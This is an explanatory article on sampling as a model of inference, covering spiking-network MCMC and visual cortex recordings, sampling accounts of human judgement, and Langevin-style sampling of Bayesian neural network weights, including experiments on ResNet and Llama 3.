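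$$\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid \text{image}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f\bigl(z^{(t)}\bigr)$$

If $f$ is 1 when the ball is near and 0 otherwise, this average estimates the probability that the ball is near.

### A spiking network that runs a Markov chain

In *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011) proved that a network of simplified spiking neurons can carry out Markov chain Monte Carlo. It can do this even though spikes, the brief electrical pulses through which neurons communicate, don't resemble the accept-or-reject step of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

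In their model, neuron $k$ represents a yes-or-no variable $z_k$. A spike switches $z_k$ to 1 for the next $\tau$ time steps, because a spike's effects last much longer than the spike itself. The neuron also has a membrane potential $u_k$, the voltage that determines how readily it fires. For the network to sample from a target distribution $p$, every neuron must satisfy

$$u_k = \log \frac{p(z_k = 1 \mid \text{all other } z)}{p(z_k = 0 \mid \text{all other } z)}$$

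The neuron's voltage has to equal the log-odds of its variable, given the current values of all the other variables. Gibbs sampling uses the same conditional probabilities.

A standard model neuron can meet this condition if the target is a Boltzmann distribution, in which variables interact only in pairs:

$$p(z) \propto \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij} z_i z_j + \sum_i b_i z_i\Bigr)$$

Here $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$ and $W_{ii} = 0$. Switching $z_k$ from 0 to 1 changes the exponent by $b_k + \sum_i W_{ki} z_i$, so this sum is the log-odds. A standard model neuron computes the same quantity, a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs from neurons that are currently on. More complicated targets require extra processing between neurons.

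Each neuron also has a counter that jumps to $\tau$ when the neuron fires and falls by one at each later step. The neuron cannot fire again while the counter is above 1. Once the counter reaches 1 or 0, the neuron fires at each step with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tau e^{-u_k}}$$

Suppose that $\tau = 20$ and that the other neurons hold $u_k$ constant at 0.847, the log-odds of a probability of 0.7. The firing probability is then 0.1045. Each spike keeps the variable on for 20 steps, and the average time off before the next spike is $(1 - 0.1045)/0.1045$, or about 8.6 steps. The variable is therefore on for an average of 20 out of every 28.6 steps, or 70% of the time.

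In a full network the voltages keep changing as other neurons switch on and off. Buesing et al. prove that the target is still the chain's only stationary distribution and that the chain converges to it. A counter can go from 20 to 19 but never from 19 to 20, so the chain violates detailed balance and they prove stationarity directly.

An experimenter or a strong sensory input can set the observed variables by holding their neurons on or off. The rest of the network then samples from the posterior over the remaining variables. A neuron that counts another's spikes for a few hundred milliseconds can estimate the probability that one variable is 1, and a neuron that responds to near-simultaneous spikes from two others can estimate the probability that both variables are 1.

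The theorem shows that spiking networks can sample, but real neurons don't satisfy all of its conditions. It requires each spike to affect other neurons for exactly as long as it prevents its own neuron from firing again. When Buesing and colleagues let neurons recover more gradually, they could prove only that each one samples correctly while its inputs stay constant. In simulations of whole networks, the resulting errors were small. More realistic shapes for the effect of a spike made the samples less accurate, though they still captured the dependencies between variables reasonably well.

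### What recordings from the visual cortex show

If variability represents uncertainty, it should change when the uncertainty changes. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, tested this in the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to edges at particular positions and orientations. Their generative model builds a patch of an image from such features:

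$$\text{image} = c \times \sum_i \text{activation}_i \times \text{feature}_i + \text{noise}$$

The number $c$ is the contrast of the patch. Each neuron's membrane potential is a sample of one activation from the posterior. The researchers set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images. They took one of the remaining four from earlier work and fitted the other three to neural recordings.

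A version with a single feature shows where the predictions come from. Let the activation have a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be $x = c \times \text{activation} + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance 1 and $c$ is known. The posterior is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{c\,x}{1 + c^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

The variance is 1 for a blank screen, 0.5 when $c = 1$ and 0.1 when $c = 3$, while the input $x$ affects only the mean. Neurons that sample from this posterior should therefore vary most when the screen is blank and less when a picture appears, especially at high contrast. Rotating a pattern of stripes should change a neuron's average response but have little effect on its variability.

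The recordings fitted these predictions. In anaesthetised cats, membrane potentials varied less at high contrast than at low contrast, even when the stripes weren't at the orientation the neuron responds to most. Changing the orientation affected the variability only slightly. In awake macaques, the Fano factor (the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean) fell when a picture appeared and fell further as contrast increased, even after correction for changes in average firing. It stayed constant across orientations.

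However, variance in this area falls by less than a factor of two when a picture appears, while a viewer's confidence about what is there may change by orders of magnitude. Orbán and colleagues argue that non-linear processing in higher visual areas can explain the difference.

The hypothesis also predicts how neurons behave without a stimulus. A blank screen provides no evidence, so the posterior equals the prior, and spontaneous activity should consist of samples from the prior. If the model fits the world, the average of the posteriors over many natural images is also the prior. In the one-feature example with $c = 3$, responses to a single image have a variance of 0.1 and the mean response varies between images with a variance of 0.9, which add up to the prior variance of 1.

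Spontaneous activity should therefore match the activity evoked by natural scenes, pooled over many of them, but it need not match the activity evoked by artificial patterns. Pietro Berkes and colleagues reported such a match in adult ferrets in 2011 and found that it developed as the animals matured. Spontaneous activity resembled responses to natural films more closely than responses to stripes or random blocks. When the researchers shuffled the spontaneous spikes on each electrode, which preserved the firing rates but destroyed the correlations between neurons, the match worsened.

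### Codes that do not need noise

Neural activity could also represent a posterior without sampling from it. In two rival proposals, neurons encode numbers that describe the distribution, much as a deterministic network can output a mean and a variance.

In a probabilistic population code, weighted sums of firing rates give the distribution's natural parameters, the coefficients in its logarithm. For a bell curve these are $1/\text{variance}$ and $\text{mean}/\text{variance}$. This makes independent evidence easy to combine, because multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms. Suppose visual evidence about a cup's position gives a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 4, while touch gives one with mean 16 and variance 2. Adding the parameters gives $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$ and $2.5 + 8 = 10.5$, which describe a bell curve with mean 14 and variance 1.33. A circuit could do this by adding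 the activity of two groups of neurons, with stronger activity meaning greater certainty.

In a distributed distributional code, the firing rate of neuron $i$ is the average of some function $\phi_i$ over the posterior:

$$r_i = \int \phi_i(z)\, p(z \mid \text{image})\, dz$$

If one neuron uses $\phi(z) = z$ and another uses $\phi(z) = z^2$, rates of 10 and 104 represent a mean of 10 and a variance of $104 - 10^2 = 4$. Other neurons can find the average of any weighted sum of these functions by taking the same weighted sum of the firing rates, without reconstructing the distribution.

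| Code | What activity represents | Combining independent evidence | Averaging over an irrelevant variable | Role of variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural sampling | Values of the hidden causes | Add each source's influence on the dynamics | Ignore the neurons for that variable | Represents uncertainty |
| Probabilistic population code | Natural parameters | Add activity | Requires non-linear operations | None required |
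| Distributed distributional code | Averages of fixed functions | Requires multiplication | Take weighted sums | None required |

Firing may still be noisy under either rival code, but the noise carries no information about the uncertainty. A noiseless circuit would represent the distribution at least as well, and a single reading would be enough. A sampler needs time to produce many samples. Orbán and colleagues assume that membrane potentials provide a new independent sample about every 20 milliseconds, which gives only ten in a fifth of a second. Estimating a probability of 0.7 from ten samples leaves a standard error of 0.14. Sampling could be faster if many neurons represented the same variable.

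Sampling is attractive mainly because it can handle complicated distributions. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, the philosopher Thomas Icard argues that codes based on parameters work well for low-level perception but do not easily extend to tasks like understanding a sentence. Haefner and colleagues reject the criticism that population codes suit only simple tasks, and point to later versions that cover many variables at once.

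### Which findings separate the codes

Proponents of all three codes wrote the 2024 paper together, and they begin by agreeing on what it means to represent a distribution. Patterns of activity must map to probability distributions, and the brain's later computations must be consistent with both that mapping and the rules of probability. A mapping alone isn't enough, because a scientist could calculate a posterior by applying Bayes' rule to the activity of a retina without showing that the brain uses one. Variability that rises and falls with uncertainty therefore doesn't establish neural sampling unless other neurons also use it as a set of samples.

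Much of the evidence offered for one code also fits the others. Supporters of population codes often cite the Fano factor, which is close to 1 in much of the cortex. But if spikes are independent samples of a yes-or-no variable that is on with a small probability $p$, the Fano factor is $1 - p$, which is also close to 1. Samples from a Markov chain are often positively correlated, which raises the Fano factor.

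Correlations between neurons are similarly ambiguous. Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, distinguish variability in how neurons encode a fixed posterior from variability in the posterior itself. For example, when an animal has learned to judge whether stripes tilt left or right, its expectation changes from trial to trial, and higher brain areas feed this expectation back to the sensory neurons. On a trial when the animal expects a rightward tilt, those neurons respond a little as if the stripes tilted right. Their activity therefore varies together and predicts the animal's choice. When other noise is small, this happens under all three codes, so these correlations are evidence that neurons represent posteriors but not that they sample from them.

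Perception can switch between interpretations. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and viewers report seeing one and then the other. Samuel Gershman and colleagues showed in 2012 that a Markov chain moving between two interpretations reproduces the typical distribution of times between switches. But Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues had already matched such data in 2011 with a network that draws samples from a population code.

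Orbán and his co-authors consider their results stronger because standard population codes tie the variability of a neuron to its average response, whereas they found changes in variability that the average did not explain. But any such test also depends on assumptions about the generative model and about what the neurons represent. Haefner and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis of a motion-sensitive area in which responses were no more variable when an object's velocity was more ambiguous. This counts against sampling only if those neurons represent velocity, which they may not. Defenders of the rival codes can reinterpret the neurons in the same way, so all three codes are hard to refute.

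Samplers also differ in their predictions. *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a network in which each sample is a position that other neurons read from the whole population. Higher firing rates made the samples more tightly clustered but did not change the Fano factors of individual neurons. A constant Fano factor therefore does not rule out sampling, and the pattern found in the visual cortex tests one version of the hypothesis.

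As of 2024, the joint paper named only one possible exception among the findings it reviewed, the similarity between spontaneous activity and average evoked activity. Sampling predicts that the distributions of the two kinds of activity match. A distributed distributional code predicts only that their average firing rates match, and a population code predicts no particular relation. But the sampling prediction assumes that the brain treats darkness as an absence of information.

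The collaborators also propose that temporarily silencing one area while recording from a connected area could distinguish the codes. In a sampling code, silence in an area means certainty that its variables are zero, so activity in the connected area should become less variable. In a population code, a silent area provides no information, so the connected area's average activity should fall.

### Human judgement from a few samples

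Psychologists have applied the sampling hypothesis to judgement without tying it to particular neurons. On Icard's account, the probability a person assigns to an event is their mental model's propensity to produce that event when it generates an example.

He illustrates this with a small network that generates rooms. Its five units stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each unit switches on with a probability that depends on which others are on. A chair appears in 81% of the rooms generated when the window and lamp are held on, and in 24% when the stove and sink are held on. The network stores neither number. This answers an old objection to the idea that the mind contains probabilities, namely that it would need too many. With 40 objects there are over a trillion possible rooms, but a network of this type needs at most 780 connection strengths.

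The answers an observer sees depend on how people use their samples. Suppose a person is asked whether a room with a window and a lamp also has a chair, and answers by imagining three such rooms and going with the majority. If each imagined room has a chair with probability 0.81, the person will say "yes" about 91% of the time, which overstates the probability in the model. With a single sample, the person would say "yes" 81% of the time, matching the model.

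Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, use sampling to explain systematic errors in human judgement. In their running example, a person briefly sees 24 dots and has to say how likely it is that there were more than 25. The person has a posterior over the number of dots but can only draw samples from it, such as 23, 26 and 24. The samples come from a Markov chain, so each tends to resemble the one before. The posterior has no built-in bias, and all the errors come from how people draw and use the samples.

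With so few samples, the proportion above 25 is a poor estimate of the probability. Someone who reported it after one sample would always say 0% or 100%. The model therefore pulls estimates towards the middle. If $S$ of $N$ samples support the event, the reported probability is

$$\frac{S + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a single sample gives an estimate of 1/3 or 2/3, which explains why people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. The same formula can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Suppose A has probability 0.10 and "A and B" has probability 0.08, and people have time to draw ten samples for A but only five for "A and B" because it is more complicated. The average reports are then $(1 + 1)/12 = 0.17$ for A and $(0.4 + 1)/7 = 0.20$ for "A and B".

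Avoiding extremes can improve calibration. If the underlying probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the samples are independent, the formula with $\alpha = 1$ gives perfectly calibrated reports. A sampler's poor calibration is easier to see in intervals. Suppose a person in the model is asked for a range that has a 60% chance of containing the true number of dots. They might draw five samples and give the second lowest and the second highest. For independent samples from a continuous distribution, the range between those two contains only a third of the posterior probability on average, so even if the posterior is perfectly calibrated, these "60%" intervals contain the truth about 33% of the time. Correlated samples usually cluster, which makes the intervals narrower still.

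People are overconfident in this way when they produce their own intervals. When an experimenter gives them an interval and asks for its probability, they show little or no overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the share of samples inside a given interval is an unbiased estimate of its probability. A sampler's calibration therefore depends on how it turns samples into answers, as well as on the distribution it samples from.

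Correlated samples may also explain anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a number on a roulette wheel before estimating what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. A Markov chain that starts at the number on the wheel and stops during burn-in would also be biased toward that number.

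The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler is appealing because it covers six kinds of response, including choices, confidence and response times. In the researchers' simulations, for example, wrong answers to difficult questions took longer than correct ones only if the samples were correlated and the person could decide when to stop sampling. But most of the agreement with human data is qualitative, and the model needs further assumptions about when people stop sampling and how they adjust their estimates. It also doesn't show that sensory neurons sample, because people could generate a few possibilities one after another even if the visual cortex used a population code.

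### What the account assumes

Neural sampling requires a generative model, noise of the right size, recurrent dynamics that run over time, and some mechanism that reads the samples.

The connections between neurons have to store the generative model. In the network that Zhang and colleagues studied, the feedforward input carries the evidence, and the recurrent connections, which run between neurons in the same population, carry the prior. The more strongly two features of the world are correlated, the stronger the recurrent connections need to be. If their strength is wrong, the network samples from the wrong posterior, even if it mixes well. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, learns to map pictures to labels and doesn't need to learn how the causes of a picture produce it.

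The noise must be the right size, for the same reason as in Langevin dynamics. In the spiking network of Buesing and colleagues, noise that halved the effect of the voltage on the log-odds would change a probability of 0.7 to 0.6. The noise need not come from a random physical process, since some spiking samplers have no noise source.

Sampling also takes time. The models of the visual cortex assume that the posterior stays fixed while the neurons sample from it, which is reasonable for a static picture in a laboratory but less so for a moving scene. Recurrent connections also have a drawback under more conventional theories of neural coding. In simulations by Zhang and his co-authors, strengthening these connections in a finite network made it harder to estimate the stimulus from the neurons' activity, because the neurons shared more of their noise. They argue that the connections would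 have a purpose if they stored a prior. Sampling may also explain other features of cortical dynamics, such as the oscillations in a recurrent circuit that Rodrigo Echeveste and colleagues optimised for sampling.

Finally, the brain has to use the samples. A downstream neuron can count spikes, but the brain may not need to reconstruct any probabilities. Icard describes a rule that adds up each possible action's value over all the samples and chooses the action with the highest total. With enough samples, this gives the same choice as an exact calculation of expected value. Orbán and colleagues suggest that higher brain areas could instead sample the decision along with the features of the image.

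## The case for sampling a network's weights

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights vary, whereas under the neural sampling hypothesis the connections between neurons stay fixed and their activity varies. Each sample is a complete setting of the weights, drawn from the posterior, and the network with those weights is an ordinary deterministic function. Averaging the forecasts of many such networks approximates the posterior predictive distribution.

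The argument for averaging predictions over several settings of a network's weights is that the training data rarely determine the weights. Many settings fit the data about equally well but give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that three of them put the probability of a tumour in a blurred scan at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25. Ordinary training would find only one of the three, so a doctor would see one probability and not know that the others differ. Averaging the three gives 0.60, and their spread is a sign that the network has seen few scans like this one.

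The method needs randomness only while it draws the weights. Once a program has stored the sampled weights, the same scan gives the same average every time.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation-based methods and is on the verge of replacing them. Those methods usually approximate the posterior with a bell curve. A Laplace approximation centres the curve on a trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the posterior there. Variational inference adjusts the centre and width to fit the posterior as closely as possible. Unlike a single bell curve, a set of samples can represent a posterior with several separate peaks.

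### Langevin dynamics on small batches

Each step of Langevin dynamics needs the gradient of the log posterior, which is a sum over all $N$ training examples. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which estimates the sum from a small batch. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick $B$ training examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the log probability that the network gives to each correct answer, add up the $B$ gradients and multiply by $N/B$. Adding the gradient of the log prior gives an estimate $\hat{g}$ of the full gradient.
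3. Move the weights by $\frac{\delta}{2}\hat{g}$, where $\delta$ is the step size.
4. Add noise to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\delta$.

After a burn-in period, the program saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, and these copies are the samples.

Without the fourth step, this is ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent. Training programs usually multiply the average gradient per example by a learning rate $\varepsilon$, which here equals $N\delta/2$, so the noise has variance $2\varepsilon/N$. With 50,000 images and a learning rate of 0.01, its standard deviation is about 0.0006 per step. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library built around this similarity to ordinary training. Its "temperature" setting multiplies the variance of the noise, and a temperature of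 zero turns the sampler back into an optimiser.

The random choice of batches is a second source of noise, and nobody designed its size to match the target. If the gradient estimate has variance $V$, batch noise adds $\delta^2 V/4$ to the variance of each step, compared with $\delta$ from the deliberate noise. For a target with mean 0 and variance 1, the long-run variance of the samples becomes

$$\frac{1 + \delta V/4}{1 - \delta/4}$$

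With $V = 40$, a step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 2.05, so the sampler greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. A step size of 0.01 gives 1.10, and 0.001 gives 1.01. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the steps over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Steps proportional to $1/t$ meet both conditions. But the chain explores more slowly as the steps shrink, and Duffield and colleagues note that practitioners often keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

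A Metropolis–Hastings test would remove the bias from large steps, but it needs the whole dataset and scales badly. Sommer, Robnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the energy error behind each rejection grows with the number of weights, so the steps have to shrink to keep the acceptance rate up. They omit the test because they think a slightly smaller step makes the bias negligible compared with the errors from a poor starting point and too few samples.

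Shahbaba and Moslemi (2026) warn in *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* that the noise from using only a batch of the data at each step can make samples less accurate and hinder exploration. Recent samplers are designed to control this noise. The one in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) goes through the batches in a random order and then in reverse, so that the largest errors cancel. Halving the step size then cuts the bias to about a quarter instead of a half.

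In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) drop the deliberate noise, so all the randomness during sampling comes from the batches. Their sampler moves through the space of weights at constant speed, and the noise changes only its direction. They prove that the sampler reaches the wrong distribution if the noise is stronger for some weights than for others, so they rescale the weights to even out the noise. They also undo any step with an unusually large energy error. Without this safeguard, an image classifier with ten classes did no better than guessing, with 10% accuracy.

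### Parallel chains that start from trained networks

The posterior of a neural network has a great many separate peaks, and a single chain tends to stay near one of them. A chain that starts at random weights may not even find a probable region. Current methods deal with both problems by running ordinary training first. In the procedure of Sommer, Robnik and colleagues:

1. The program trains several networks from different random starting weights, stopping each one when it no longer improves on held-out data.
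2. A separate chain starts from each trained network and runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning.
3. Each chain runs for another 10,000 steps, and the program saves every tenth or every hundredth setting of the weights.
4. The forecast averages all the saved networks from all the chains.

The chain starts at a trained network, which sits close to a peak in probability density, so it needs a warm-up to move out to where most of the probability lies. In a bell curve over 10,000 independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all draws land about 100 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre.

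Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from such a start takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. The chains can also run in parallel on separate processors.

Starting the chains from trained networks does not resolve Neal's objection to combining runs that are each confined to one mode. Each chain still contributes the same number of samples, whatever the posterior probability of its region. Very long chains would eventually correct the proportions, but these chains are short by design. Sommer and Rügamer list better weighting of the samples as an open research problem.

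### How sampled networks compare with ordinary ones

Sommer and Rügamer support their position with results from several papers, including these three:

| Network | Baseline | Measure | Baseline result | Sampling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | Ensemble of eight networks | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| | | Log score (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.260 |
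| Wide image classifier, 73 million weights | One network with averaged weights | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| | | Log score (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion weights | One fine-tuned network | Detection of unfamiliar text (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The first comparison, by Sommer, Diao and colleagues, used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The baseline was a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starts. This is a strong baseline, but it averaged only eight networks at prediction time, while the sampling forecast averaged 800 (100 from each of eight chains). An older sampler, a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics whose step size repeatedly rises and falls, did about as well as the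 new one. The gain therefore seems to come from sampling in general rather than from the new algorithm.

A single chain had an accuracy of 0.886 and a log score of 0.355. That beat a single ordinary network (0.854 and 0.439) but not the ensemble of eight, so exploring one region thoroughly helped less here than visiting eight regions briefly. A Laplace approximation around one network was slightly more accurate than the single chain, at 0.892, but its log score was worse. Sommer and Rügamer's statement that sampling beat the Laplace approximation on both measures is therefore true for accuracy only when the eight chains are combined.

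They also cite a much smaller problem, predicting an aerofoil measurement with a network of three 16-unit layers, where a single chain matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time. The two results suggest that the value of exploring around one solution varies a lot between problems, and a tiny regression network is a poor guide to large ones.

In the second comparison, Paulin and colleagues also classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Their baseline averages the weights from the last stretch of training into one network, which usually generalises better than the final weights alone. They measured calibration with a variant of the expected calibration error that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Sampling cut this error from 0.0138 to 0.0054, while accuracy barely changed (0.894 against 0.898). They ran the experiment only four times and did not compare this network with an ensemble.

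Paulin and colleagues sampled the weights of smaller networks that classified clothing, hair colour and chest X-rays. Sampling around each trained network improved accuracy slightly and calibration more, compared with an ensemble of the same number of trained networks. But these samplers did not target the full posterior, because an added term pulled the weights back towards the trained solution and kept each chain near it. On the clothing pictures, two samplers that targeted the full posterior performed worse with the same amount of computation. Better forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a sampler has come closer to the posterior.

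The third comparison is the most relevant to language models. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, a 2024 language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They did this once with ordinary training and ten times in parallel with a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each system then completed 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one.

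The headline figures of 0.95 and 0.80 use different measures of uncertainty. The single network's 0.80 is based on the total entropy of its forecast, the only measure available for it. The ten sampled copies scored 0.90 on that measure and 0.95 on epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between copies. A single long chain scored 0.17 on epistemic uncertainty, much worse than guessing, probably because it stayed near one mode and its samples were almost identical.

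The sampled copies were worse at predicting the English text, with a loss of 4.40 compared with 4.20, so they gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 1.2% instead of 1.5%. Repeated runs of ordinary training varied with a standard deviation of 0.14, so chance may account for some of the gap. The experiment also lacks an important baseline of ten copies fine-tuned by ordinary training, without which nobody can tell how much of the better detection came from sampling rather than from having ten copies. Telling English from Samoan is far easier than noticing a plausible but false scientific claim.

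### Cheaper relatives

Deep ensembles, the baseline in the first comparison, date from a 2017 paper by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Each network ends up near some peak of the posterior, and the networks' disagreement measures uncertainty. Duffield and colleagues show that parallel Langevin chains become a deep ensemble when the noise is set to zero. The ensemble covers several peaks but leaves out the spread around each one, and it counts every network equally.

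Duffield and colleagues add that the missing noise is very small for large datasets, so an ensemble already approximates the posterior "in some sense". But small steps of noise add up in directions that the data hardly constrain. In the example with 50,000 images, 10,000 steps of noise alone would move a weight about 0.06 in such a direction, a hundred times as far as one step.

Test-time dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Programs normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times on the same input and treating the variation between runs as uncertainty. They showed that this has a Bayesian interpretation, in which each run samples which parts of the network to include. Duffield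 and colleagues consider it a more restricted approximation than sampling the weights themselves.

The amount of variation also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer usually chooses. Suppose a unit contributes 10 points to the score for one answer. If dropout switches it off 10% of the time and scales up its contribution in the remaining runs to preserve the average, the contribution has a standard deviation of 3.3. At a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 10. The weights and the evidence behind them are the same in both cases, so the spread needs checking against real errors before anyone treats it as a measure of uncertainty.

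Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, object that dropout discards part of what the network has computed. They instead keep every unit on and randomly switch each one between two non-linear functions, the network's usual one and a substitute. The network trains with this switching so that its weights adapt to it. At prediction time, five runs give an average forecast and a variance. The method requires training only one network, whereas an ensemble of five requires training five. However, the variation comes from the choice of functions, and the paper does not derive it from a posterior over the weights. Because the paper specifies no other target distribution, only tests against outcomes can show what the variance means.

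### The cold posterior effect

The most awkward finding for Bayesian neural networks is that a distorted posterior often predicts better than the real one. Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020. They raised the posterior to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto p(w \mid D)^{1/T}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the best-fitting weights. If two settings of the weights have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.25 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16. As $T$ approaches zero, only the peaks remain, as in ordinary training. If the prior and the model were right and the samples accurate, forecasts should on average be best at $T = 1$, but Wenzel and colleagues found that lowering the temperature below 1 improved them.

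One reply is that cooling helps because the sampling is inaccurate. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with exact gradients. According to Paulin and colleagues, one such result took 60 million passes through the data. With these more accurate samples, Izmailov's group found little benefit from cooling. Duffield and colleagues then tested several methods at different temperatures on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Cooling helped the bell-curve approximations a great deal but the stochastic-gradient samplers only slightly. With parallel chains, it made the forecasts worse. Since parallel chains at zero temperature are a deep ensemble, this is also some evidence that Langevin noise improves an ensemble's forecasts.

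A second reply is that the posterior rests on assumptions that don't match the training data. Many image classifiers train on flipped and cropped copies of each picture, but the formula for the posterior assumes a fixed set of independent examples. Standard classifiers also allow for more label errors than carefully checked datasets contain. Clean labels then count as weak evidence, so the posterior spreads its probability too widely, and cooling compensates for this. Sommer and Rügamer cite two 2022 papers, by Gregor Bachmann and colleagues and by Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues, for explanations of this kind.

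The assumed probability of each label given the weights is one of the two factors that define the posterior, which is the sampler's target distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the target is wrong too, and a perfect sampler would reproduce the error, as in the factory example. This counts against Sommer and Rügamer's conclusion that the target is not to blame. The later work still helps explain the effect and gives users a reason to test their assumptions about the labels before trusting the posterior.

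### Priors, convergence and prediction costs

Critics also find the prior arbitrary. The usual prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, although nobody has beliefs about individual weights. The curve's width also varies, with Sommer, Diao and colleagues using a variance of 1 and Duffield and colleagues using 1/40 for the film reviews. Sommer and Rügamer reply that such priors have worked well in recent experiments and may help to prevent overfitting, much as independent random starting weights work well in ordinary training. That is a good reason to use the prior, but it justifies the forecasts by their test results, not by showing that the posterior expresses what a rational observer should believe.

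There is also no way to prove that a chain has converged in a network with millions of weights. The usual diagnostics compare weights between chains, which is of little use here because different weights can define the same function. In a layer of 16 units, swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so reordering that layer alone gives about 21 trillion equivalent versions of the network. Two chains could agree on every prediction while $\widehat{R}$ for the weights indicated that they had not converged. Comparing predictions avoids this problem, but Sommer and Rügamer warn that it can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike. The error bounds that Paulin and colleagues prove assume a posterior with a single peak, which is one reason they keep each chain near one solution.

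Sommer and Rügamer accept that sampling "remains an approximate method" and argue that it should be judged by whether it beats other approximations. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants good forecasts, but it gives up much of sampling's theoretical advantage, since the guarantee that MCMC reaches its target distribution applies only to chains far longer than these. Sommer, Diao and colleagues caution that a good log score does not necessarily mean the samples represent the posterior faithfully.

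The most practical objection is that prediction takes a lot of computation, because every saved network has to process every new input. Ten chains with 1,000 samples each require 10,000 runs per input, and ten processors working in parallel would still take 1,000 times as long as one run of one network. Sommer and Rügamer give the same factor of 1,000 as the upper end for recent methods, even with parallel processing. Saving the networks also takes a lot of storage. One copy of the ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 800 copies take 36 gigabytes.

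They propose saving all the samples on cheap disks and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives nearly the same forecasts. Many of the samples are redundant, because successive states of a chain resemble each other. They describe this compression as the next important research problem, so for now the full set is still needed. If the samples were compressed into a single network that output the average forecast directly, prediction would no longer require any samples.

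### How far the method reaches for language models

Sampling all the weights of a language model is possible if the model is small. Sommer, Diao and colleagues sampled all 10.8 million weights of a model that predicts the next character in a modernised version of Shakespeare. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing among. Sampling around one trained network reduced perplexity from 5.04 to 4.78. An ensemble of four ordinary networks did better, at 4.45, and sampling around each of those four reduced perplexity further to 4.30.

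Llama 3 has about 740 times as many weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes 16 gigabytes and ten copies take 160, and all ten would have to process every token. Sommer and Rügamer concede that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, but point out that ordinary training at that scale is too. They add that a company able to train a model like GPT-5 could afford to store several copies. The company would also have to pay to run them, which matters more for a product with many users.

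The usual compromise is to freeze most of the pretrained weights and sample the rest. In the Llama 3 experiment, ten versions of the last attention layer add only about 4.4 gigabytes to the shared model. The earlier layers produce the same output for every version, so a program needs to run them only once per input.

Low-rank adapters are smaller still. An adapter keeps a matrix of original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has only 65,536. Sommer and Rügamer cite Duffield and colleagues as an example of sampling adapters, but that paper's adapter experiment used a Laplace approximation, which helped Llama 2 learn from a series of books without forgetting the earlier ones. There is therefore less evidence for sampling in large language models than in image classifiers.

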